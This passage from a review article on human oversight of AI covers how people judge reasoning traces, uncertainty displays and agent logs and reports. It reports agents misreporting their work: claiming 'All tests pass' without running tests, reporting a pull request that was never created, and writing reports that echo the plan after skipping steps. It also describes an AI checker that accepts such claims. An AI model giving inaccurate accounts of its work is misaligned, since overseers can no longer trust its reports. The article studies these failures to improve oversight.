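Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They also reduced people's interest in finding out more. When the AI was wrong, 65.3% said they would ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 27.6% after reading an explanation. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes a study with similar results, in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

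Sources helped in both cases, although 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When people opened a source, they spent about twice as long on the question and answered correctly more often, especially when the AI was wrong. For agents, the closest equivalent may be a link from a claim to the file or test result that supports it.

### Which errors do readers notice?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one item each: a picture, a description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. In some items the reasoning was sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

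| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps are the hardest errors to notice because nothing on the page marks them. They were also the most common error the researchers found in reasoning from six models, appearing in about 56–68% of it. A reader would have even less chance of spotting another kind of omission, in which a hint changes a model's answer but never appears in its trace. However, some people may have left a missing step unreported because they thought it too obvious to need stating, not because they overlooked it.

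People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Confident wording also made readers less critical. Across all items, they reported an error 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might". Their trust ratings hardly changed, so those ratings alone would not have revealed this effect. People would probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use, because participants were asked directly whether the reasoning contained one.

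Contradictions in an explanation can help readers notice that an answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways too.

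One reason to let users open the full trace is that a summary might leave out contradictions in the reasoning. Such a summary would be easier to read, but contradictions are one of the few signs of error that people often notice.

### Making people follow the steps

People can also work through the AI's steps themselves. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* with 233 people who checked ten factual claims. An AI had split each claim into three smaller ones, used documents to judge each one, and combined the results. It was right about seven of the ten claims.

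Everyone made an initial decision before seeing the AI's verdict. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw the smaller claims and the AI's answer to each. Two further groups had to judge the smaller claims themselves before seeing any of the AI's answers, and one of these also had to rate how useful each document was. This last task was meant to work like cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think before they accept advice. The figures below combine the accuracy rates that the paper reports for each claim:

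| Task | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| See the verdict and the steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Judge the steps first | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Judge the steps and rate the documents | 74% | 32% | 62% |

No group did better overall than the people who saw only the model's verdict. People who also saw its reasoning steps were no better at accepting correct verdicts, and they caught fewer wrong ones. Having people judge the steps first seemed to reverse the drop in wrong verdicts caught, but they then rejected more correct verdicts.

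Only the people who also rated documents reported significantly higher mental demand on the NASA-TLX, and they made the least accurate decisions. Doing extra work on the reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee better checking.

He and colleagues still see some value in the step-by-step method when the AI is misleading, but the evidence is thin because the AI was misleading on only three claims. People who judged the steps first did much better on one of these claims than people who saw just the verdict, slightly better on another and much worse on the third. People who judged the smaller claims accurately also made better final decisions, but perhaps only because careful people do well at both.

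### When does showing reasoning help?

The best case for showing reasoning comes from tasks where people can check every step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. The error detection rate was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with a diagram that linked each quantity to the next. People also took less time with the diagram, at 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7 for plain text. Two other interactive formats gave results in between.

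All three interactive formats reduced extraneous load by keeping the problem in view and giving each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared, so people had less to remember. But the solutions had only four to seven steps. Nine in ten solutions in the researchers' collection also contained an error, so people had more reason to look carefully than users of a reliable agent do. Everyone saw reasoning with the answers, so the experiment compares layouts and can't show that reasoning is better than none.

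Adding structure to a model's reasoning doesn't always help people judge it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 people and found that plain step-by-step text worked best. With it, people located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct reasoning. With a format that began with a plan, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%, though more people chose this format as their favourite than any other. These percentages are based on at most 50 judgements per format, so they are uncertain.

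The two experiments may contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how people moved through it, while Lim and colleagues compared different texts, some of which also included a plan or template to read.

A third experiment also suggests that extra text can cancel out the benefit of a clearer structure. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write self-contained steps that people could check one at a time, which made its responses about three times as long. The 80 participants found these steps easier to use and more useful than ordinary reasoning, but their accuracy in judging answers did not differ significantly (62% with the steps and 68% with ordinary reasoning).

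As in the convoy experiment, people's preferences were a poor guide to which display helped them. Visible reasoning can also impress people for reasons unrelated to checking the answer. *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that a chatbot's displayed "thinking" affected how competent and empathetic people thought it was, and that they were disappointed when the reply fell short of that thinking.

Reasoning can also improve decisions by making people more likely to accept answers from an AI that is usually right. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If these effects held for an AI that was right 80% of the time, people's overall accuracy would rise from about 58% with the answer alone to about 66% with an explanation.

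The explanations made people slightly worse at judging the 20% of answers that were wrong, and catching those is the main reason to have a person review an agent's work. Helping people accept correct answers would be a real benefit if the main problem were people rejecting them, but people could reach 80% accuracy by accepting every answer without reading it.

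## What happens when the display says how unsure the AI is?

Reasoning text often makes people more willing to accept an AI's answers, including the wrong ones. An uncertainty display is meant only to show people which answers need checking. If the billing agent puts 97% beside one refund total and 60% beside another, the developer only has to read two numbers to know which total to check first. This works only if the numbers are accurate and people act on them, and experiments have found problems with both.

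### Where the figure comes from

One source is the probability of each word. A language model writes in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each piece is before writing it. Software usually stores the logarithm of this probability, which is 0 for a piece that is certain and falls further below 0 for less likely ones. To get one figure for a word, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the log probabilities of its parts and subtract the exponential of that average from 1. Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with log probabilities of -0.05, -0.70 and -0.15 (invented values):

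- average: (-0.05 - 0.70 - 0.15) / 3 = -0.30
- uncertainty: 1 - exp(-0.30) = 1 - 0.74 = 0.26, or 26%

The middle part had a probability of about 50%, and the chance of the model writing all three parts was about 41%. Averaging keeps long words from looking doubtful just because they have more parts, but it also hides one weak part among strong ones. Word probabilities also reflect the choice of wording, not just the facts. A model could give "refund" and "reimbursement" equal probabilities even when there is no doubt about the amount.

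A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the replies can be nearly useless. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

Software can also run the same question through a model several times and measure how often the answers agree. If the refund is $40 in seven out of ten answers, the confidence is 70%. Some versions group answers by meaning, so that "$40" and "forty dollars" count as the same. Every extra answer takes computing time, so repeating an hour of an agent's work ten times would rarely be practical. Confidence will also look high if the model makes the same mistake every time.

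The best way to estimate an AI's confidence seems to depend on the model and the task. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place. The probabilities the AI assigned to its moves averaged 97%, but only 53% of the moves were right. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one gave much more accurate figures. However, the paper cites earlier work in which word probabilities were well calibrated on some multiple-choice tests.

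### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about old invoices and shows one of two confidence levels beside each answer. These numbers are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right if calibrated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 25 |

The agent is overconfident by 20 points in the first row and 10 points in the second. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 15 points. Researchers call this weighted average the expected calibration error.

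A developer with time to check half of the answers would sensibly check the 60% group and expect about five errors among the rest, but there would be 15. Reading the display more carefully wouldn't help, because nothing on it shows that answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time.

People can learn to correct for this if they find out quickly when the AI is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, and told them the answer after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When they reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never properly learned to use it.

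The conditions were favourable because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have reached 97%, and the whole experiment took about nine minutes. By contrast, a developer may not learn for weeks that a refund total was wrong, and by then may not remember what confidence the agent showed.

A display can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to check. For example, an agent that is right 60 times out of 100 could put 60% beside every answer. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

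According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models typically score 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, reducing errors from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean discarding more than half of the right ones. If a display flagged those answers instead, the user would have to check more than 60 out of every 100, and most would turn out to be right. Checking them could take much more effort than reading the flags.

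### One figure, or one for every step or word?

A long answer can contain some claims that are almost certain and others that are little more than guesses, and a single figure hides the difference. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether more detailed figures help. Their 192 participants, most of whom had university degrees and none of whom had medical jobs, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, and half of these answers were wrong. Before deciding, people could follow links in the answer or search the web. Each group of 48 had a different display:

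- no uncertainty figure
- one figure for the whole answer, stated by the model and drawn as a red bar
- a figure for each reasoning step, also based on the model's own statements, in a diagram connecting the main claim to arguments for and against it
- a figure for each word, calculated from word probabilities as above, with darker red behind the more uncertain words.

| | No figure | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
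|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Colouring the words made people agree with the AI more, by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. This may be because a wrong answer can have only a few red words, which could make the rest look safe.

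Figures for the whole answer and for each step made people less confident in their own answers. The step-by-step diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no figures. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. That could be harmful, because people who opened sources in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues answered correctly more often.

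The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the displays also differed in how they estimated uncertainty and in their graphics. A diagram of arguments, for example, might reduce checking even without any figures on it. The researchers argue that each level of detail has its own usual method, so using the same one throughout would have been unrealistic. The results can help in choosing between these displays, but not in working out why their effects differ. The researchers also made more than 30 comparisons with the group that saw no figures, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance.

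The researchers deliberately left the estimates as the model produced them. Such estimates are often overconfident, so more accurate ones might have led to better decisions. The researchers didn't measure workload, and the time people took did not differ significantly between displays. Some people found the coloured words a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

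### Earlier experiments on wording

An experiment from September 2023 with a very similar set-up did find a gain in accuracy. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight medical questions, most of them with answers from Microsoft's Copilot that were right half the time. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which is a phrase that expresses doubt. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table shows the percentage of people's final answers that were correct:

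| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

Overall, only the first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with the AI without hedges. They also made people less willing to use the system.

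The researchers added the hedges to a random half of the questions, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more cautious in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other questions answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any. General caution helps when half the answers are wrong, but with a reliable agent it would mostly lead to unnecessary checking.

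These hedges helped when the later displays didn't, possibly because they replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer and so were hard to miss. The groups were also about twice as large, which made an effect easier to detect.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well ordinary text conveys a model's uncertainty to readers. They had 301 people read explanations of answers from three models, all since superseded, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The readers did not see the models' internal probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

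The gap narrowed when the wording, which ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers found this by selecting the matching cases afterwards, so nobody used a system designed to match its wording to its confidence. Even in those cases, people did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. A developer who can run a test or open the invoice is better able to act on a warning.

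### Numbers, words and colours

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about chatbot answers with labels such as 85% confidence. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

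In an experiment from the same paper, 5,151 people saw AI answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a percentage, a label or another indicator of confidence or sources, and others had no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the AI was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever display they saw. The experiment measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show which format would help them reject wrong answers.

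Words have their own ambiguities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same thing, yet they are 32 points apart. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance may account for some of the gap. Still, a designer who lets the model choose its own phrases can't be sure how people will interpret them.

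Models can learn to express uncertainty in numbers or in words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that models trained to give numbers matched their underlying confidence only slightly better than models trained to use words. The choice can therefore depend on which format readers understand and can act on.

Colour lets people scan a long answer quickly, but results with it conflict. In the medical experiment, colouring words increased agreement with wrong answers. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. They cite another in which programmers finished faster when the display highlighted code they were likely to have to edit. Highlighting likely edits may be more useful than highlighting improbable words, since an unusual variable name can be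 correct.

### Do people learn to ignore hedges?

If every answer includes a hedge, people can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that 62% of the answers they analysed from Grok, xAI's chatbot, included wording that expressed uncertainty or limits. There is little direct evidence that people stop noticing such wording, though it would be natural if they did.

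In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) concludes from a survey of 52 people that people become used to AI disclaimers. However, the survey compared where disclaimers appeared on the page, not how often people had already seen them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the overall average of 3.25, so it's unclear what the ratings measured.

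The evidence is better on refusals, the strongest way for an AI to express doubt. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses from an AI that never refused to answer, refused occasionally or refused often. People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they could tell that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent. People also didn't consider the answers from an AI that sometimes refused any more accurate than those from an AI that always answered.

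Milder hedges can be unpopular too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a 2025 word-game experiment in which people were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that contained hedges or expressions of confidence.

Hedges are much more useful when they appear on the AI's wrong answers. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had placed the right piece. Those who saw only its ordinary messages, and not the board, accepted 78% of the wrong moves. When the AI described the piece it had placed and hedged on its wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

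That was a best case, because the researchers already knew which moves were wrong and hedged those. When they instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely separated right moves from wrong ones (an AUC of about 0.55), people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. Random hedges may have helped in the medical experiment because people there could look up the answer, while the people judging the puzzle had no other way to check.

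### What people do in real conversations

Outside experiments, nobody asks people to judge each answer, so they may take less notice of uncertainty. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to have collected. When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of replies asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", or disputed the answer.

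Users replied in much the same way whether or not an answer expressed uncertainty. When it did, the ratio of requests for confirmation to acceptances was 10% higher, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 4% higher. The difference was clearer in technical help, where answers that expressed uncertainty were followed by more requests for confirmation but fewer disputes. These comparisons account for topic, answer length and other factors, but they can't show that the wording caused the replies.

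About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. A user who wanted to check a claim would often have had to search for the evidence or ask the same chatbot again.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the tenth with the most questioning asked the AI to support its answers or disputed them more than 70% of the time. Conversations with this much questioning were more common in technical help than in writing tasks. The average of 28.7% therefore doesn't mean that a typical user questions every third or fourth answer.

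A language model classified the replies behind these figures, and only one person checked a sample of its work. The records also can't show whether someone searched the web, ran the code or asked a colleague without mentioning it, so Biswas and Lin probably missed some checking. That unrecorded checking may be the most important kind for an agent's user.

### How uncertainty builds up over many steps

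An agent's result usually depends on a series of steps, and the small risk of error in each one adds up. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 50 steps, it falls to 36%. A developer who sees 98% beside every step could easily assume that the result is almost certainly right.

The true figure also depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 20 steps each and gets 40 of the 2,000 steps wrong, so a stated confidence of 98% is perfectly calibrated for individual steps. If the 40 errors fall in 40 different tasks, 60 tasks are free of errors, but if they all fall in two tasks, 98 are. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) also argue formally, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that calibrated figures for each step don't guarantee a calibrated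 figure for the whole task.

Agents' errors are unlikely to be independent, because each step builds on earlier ones. If the billing agent misreads the refund rule at step 3, the next ten steps may follow correctly from the wrong rule. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked in their experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps. Multiplying the confidence figures can also underestimate the agent's chance of success, since it may notice a failed test and repair its mistake.

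In the same experiments, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages. Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration at several points during a task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from signals throughout its run, because methods designed for single answers miss how uncertainty builds up.

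Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the model. If a payment service returns an out-of-date balance, the agent may assign high probabilities to the words as it copies the balance, then report high confidence in the wrong total. The developer could catch this by checking when the agent fetched the balance, but a confidence figure alone wouldn't prompt them to check. A single figure at the end of the task would also come too late to stop a harmful step and wouldn't show which step to inspect.

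## Can people follow what an agent is doing, live or afterwards?

To find out which step of a task went wrong, a person has to either watch the agent work or go through the record afterwards. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review the result. A developer would probably do the same with a billing agent that takes an hour to finish.

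### Reviewing a finished task

All three studies used Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its standard display shows browser screenshots alongside a list of the planned steps, a description of every action and a summary after each group of actions.

The participants, who all worked for a large technology company, each gave the agent three tasks at the same time. They could edit its plans, take over the browser and try again, so these are the results of the person and the agent together:

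| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every appetizer with tuna on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Many of the errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents can get a different price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The person read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two.

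Participants found the display long and repetitive. One said that if they didn't check something immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". Others had doubts but didn't follow them up. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The study had no other display for comparison, so people might have missed just as many errors with a better one. The researchers therefore tried some alternatives.

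### Steps, sources or requirements

In the next study, 12 people judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were right. Eight of them had taken part before. Each person used three displays, all shorter than the standard trace:

- a flowchart, with a box for each important action and arrows for the order
- a short text justifying the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots
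- a list of the requirements that the answer had to meet, ticked if the agent had met them, followed by the assumptions it had made.

For the billing task, a flowchart might show that the agent opened the billing code, changed a function and ran the tests. A list might include "refunds include tax" as a requirement and "refunds go back to the original card" as an assumption.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
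|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The list's large apparent advantage over the flowchart is uncertain, because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own three tasks, two of them with wrong answers, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. People took longest with the list. They could still use the standard trace, and went back to it eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so some of the list's advantage may have come from reading the trace more.

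People's explanations of their decisions are more informative than the percentages. Half of them accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote about a wrong answer. A flowchart encourages this because opening the right web page looks the same in the chart whether or not the agent misread the page. Four people treated the existence of evidence as a reason to accept a wrong answer, and some didn't open all the screenshots.

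A record detailed enough to contain the error is too long for most people to read closely, while a summary can leave out the step that failed and still look sensible. Removing the steps altogether doesn't solve the problem either, since several people felt lost when they saw requirements without the process behind them.

On average, people also liked the standard trace least, but the eight whom the researchers asked about checking ranked it the most useful display for that because of its detail.

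### An interface that raised confidence more than accuracy

For the last study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard display and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes for each task.

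| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy comes from two judgements, as people got 35 of 48 right with the standard display and 37 with the new interface. Judging by the paper's averages, they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each, and rejected two right answers with the standard display but none with the new interface. So the new interface apparently didn't help people catch any more errors, and they were more confident about the errors they missed than about the ones they caught.

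The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the notes on each task by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a green tick. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error in another part of the task. In a product, software would have to write these notes, and it could add its own mistakes.

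Twelve people are too few to show which interface is better. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent suggests that accuracy with the new interface could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 21 points better. The rise in participants' confidence when they missed errors is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to a very large one. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people miss errors than of which display would prevent it.

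People asked what the agent had looked for and not found, which sources it had ignored and what other choices it could have made. Even a perfect display of the agent's steps would have left these out. The list of assumptions covers part of this, and many participants praised it. People also disagreed about what counted as a right answer. One accepted five tuna recipes out of six as "probably good enough". Three noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day and suggested different ways to handle this, such as using the average or the highest price.

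### How accurate is the agent's own account?

Someone who doesn't want to read the trace can read the agent's final message instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares these final reports with logs of what the agents did in 5,851 sessions where real developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The software around the agent records the log automatically, so the log doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work.

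On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. Still, someone who reads only the report learns little about the process. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak sign of problems with the code.

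In sessions with a recorded plan, agents dropped 28% of the planned steps on average. When they kept to the plan, their reports tended to match the log. More worryingly, the further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled it instead of the log. If the billing agent planned to read the code, change a function and run the tests, but skipped the tests, its report might still read as if it had done all three.

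This finding rests on a coarse method, which sorts everything into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compares the order in which the types appear. A report can therefore resemble the plan on this measure without containing a false statement. Leaving the plan also wasn't a bad sign in itself, since developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code when the agent had done so.

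Some reports contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), when the log showed only that it had inspected some automated checks and read some files.

This study can't be used to estimate how common such claims are. The researchers had a language model compare the reports with the logs, and it found 35.3% of the claims unsupported. A person then checked 99 of the model's decisions by hand and found support for only 36% of those claims, while the model had judged 67% supported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's figure. The hand-checked figure isn't a general rate either, because they sampled across the model's verdicts and only from claims that simple text matching couldn't settle.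 Still, the model's tendency to accept unsupported claims is a problem for anyone who hopes to have one AI check another's report.

Another approach is to have an AI pick out the few decisions the user should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight language models do this. In one test, they took records of 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, and cut each record off just before the objection. The model had to identify the decision that needed checking and point to the evidence.

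With the raw record, the models pointed to at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues then used a program to group the record by task and link each request to the actions and replies that followed, which raised the range to 37% to 61%. Longer records were harder for the models, as they are for people. On average, three models found relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of the raw records and 42% of the longest third. Grouping raised the figure for the longest third to about 53%.

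Passing tests isn't enough to show that a program works as documented. In another experiment, the researchers changed programs so that they no longer did what their documentation described but still passed all the existing tests. For example, a program meant to count only exact answers as correct might also accept answers with a similar meaning. Even with the grouped record, the best average score for locating the altered code was about 0.6 out of 1.

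Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on problems that others had reported. In one, a check of an online service had passed only because the program reused a stored reply and never contacted the service. In another, a model's score had risen because some of its test data had ended up in its training data. Codex didn't tell the user about the main problem in any of the five tasks until the researchers added the review step. Five chosen cases can show that such a review is possible, but not how often it would work or how many needless warnings it would produce. The researchers also didn't test whether users who receive these warnings make better decisions.

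### Short updates during a wait

Much of the difficulty of following a finished task comes from having to take in everything at once. An agent can instead report as it works, and products differ widely in how much they show. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, describe the coding tool Cursor as showing almost nothing until it finishes, with details on request. Manus, a general-purpose agent, describes each step as it works. The search tool Perplexity previews its steps but doesn't show intermediate results.

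The researchers compared a car assistant that stayed silent while working with one that gave regular updates. The 45 participants, recruited through a car company, sat in a mock-up car and read out requests such as finding a contact's address in an email, planning the route and adding a charging stop if the battery would run low. In half the tasks, they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

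The silent version displayed "I am planning..." and then gave one long answer. The other version spoke and displayed an update about every five seconds, such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts", and ended with a shorter summary. Both took the same total time, 26 seconds for the simpler request and 45 seconds for the longer one, but the version with updates felt faster:

| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | Silent | With updates |
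|---|---|---|
| 26-second task | 4.10 | 5.19 |
| 45-second task | 3.62 | 4.97 |

The updates lowered task load by about 4 points out of 100 and raised trust by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small but statistically significant. The researchers had expected load to rise because people would have more messages to deal with. Most of the fall came from lower frustration, so the updates made waiting less unpleasant, but mental demand didn't change significantly.

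Participants offered another explanation, that the updates divided the information into smaller pieces. "It's the same information, but a complete dump is harder to absorb," one said. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of breaking the silence. It also didn't include a version that only said "working on it", so the results don't show how much the content of the updates mattered. The driving task wasn't very demanding, since it didn't significantly increase task load. The results are also people's ratings, not measurements of how well they stayed in their lane, so the updates could have distracted drivers without the experiment detecting it.

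In interviews afterwards, people said they would want less detail as the assistant proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less," one said. Most wanted more detail for actions with serious consequences, such as sending an email, and they wanted the assistant to ask when a request was ambiguous. Some preferred a single summary while music was playing, but others still wanted every update, and many asked for a way to mute the assistant.

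These were predictions from people who had used the assistant for one session of about an hour. Kirmayr and colleagues didn't test a version that reduced detail over time. Such a version might suit users and still make errors harder to notice, since it would show less detail when people had the least reason to check.

### Why updates helped when long traces didn't

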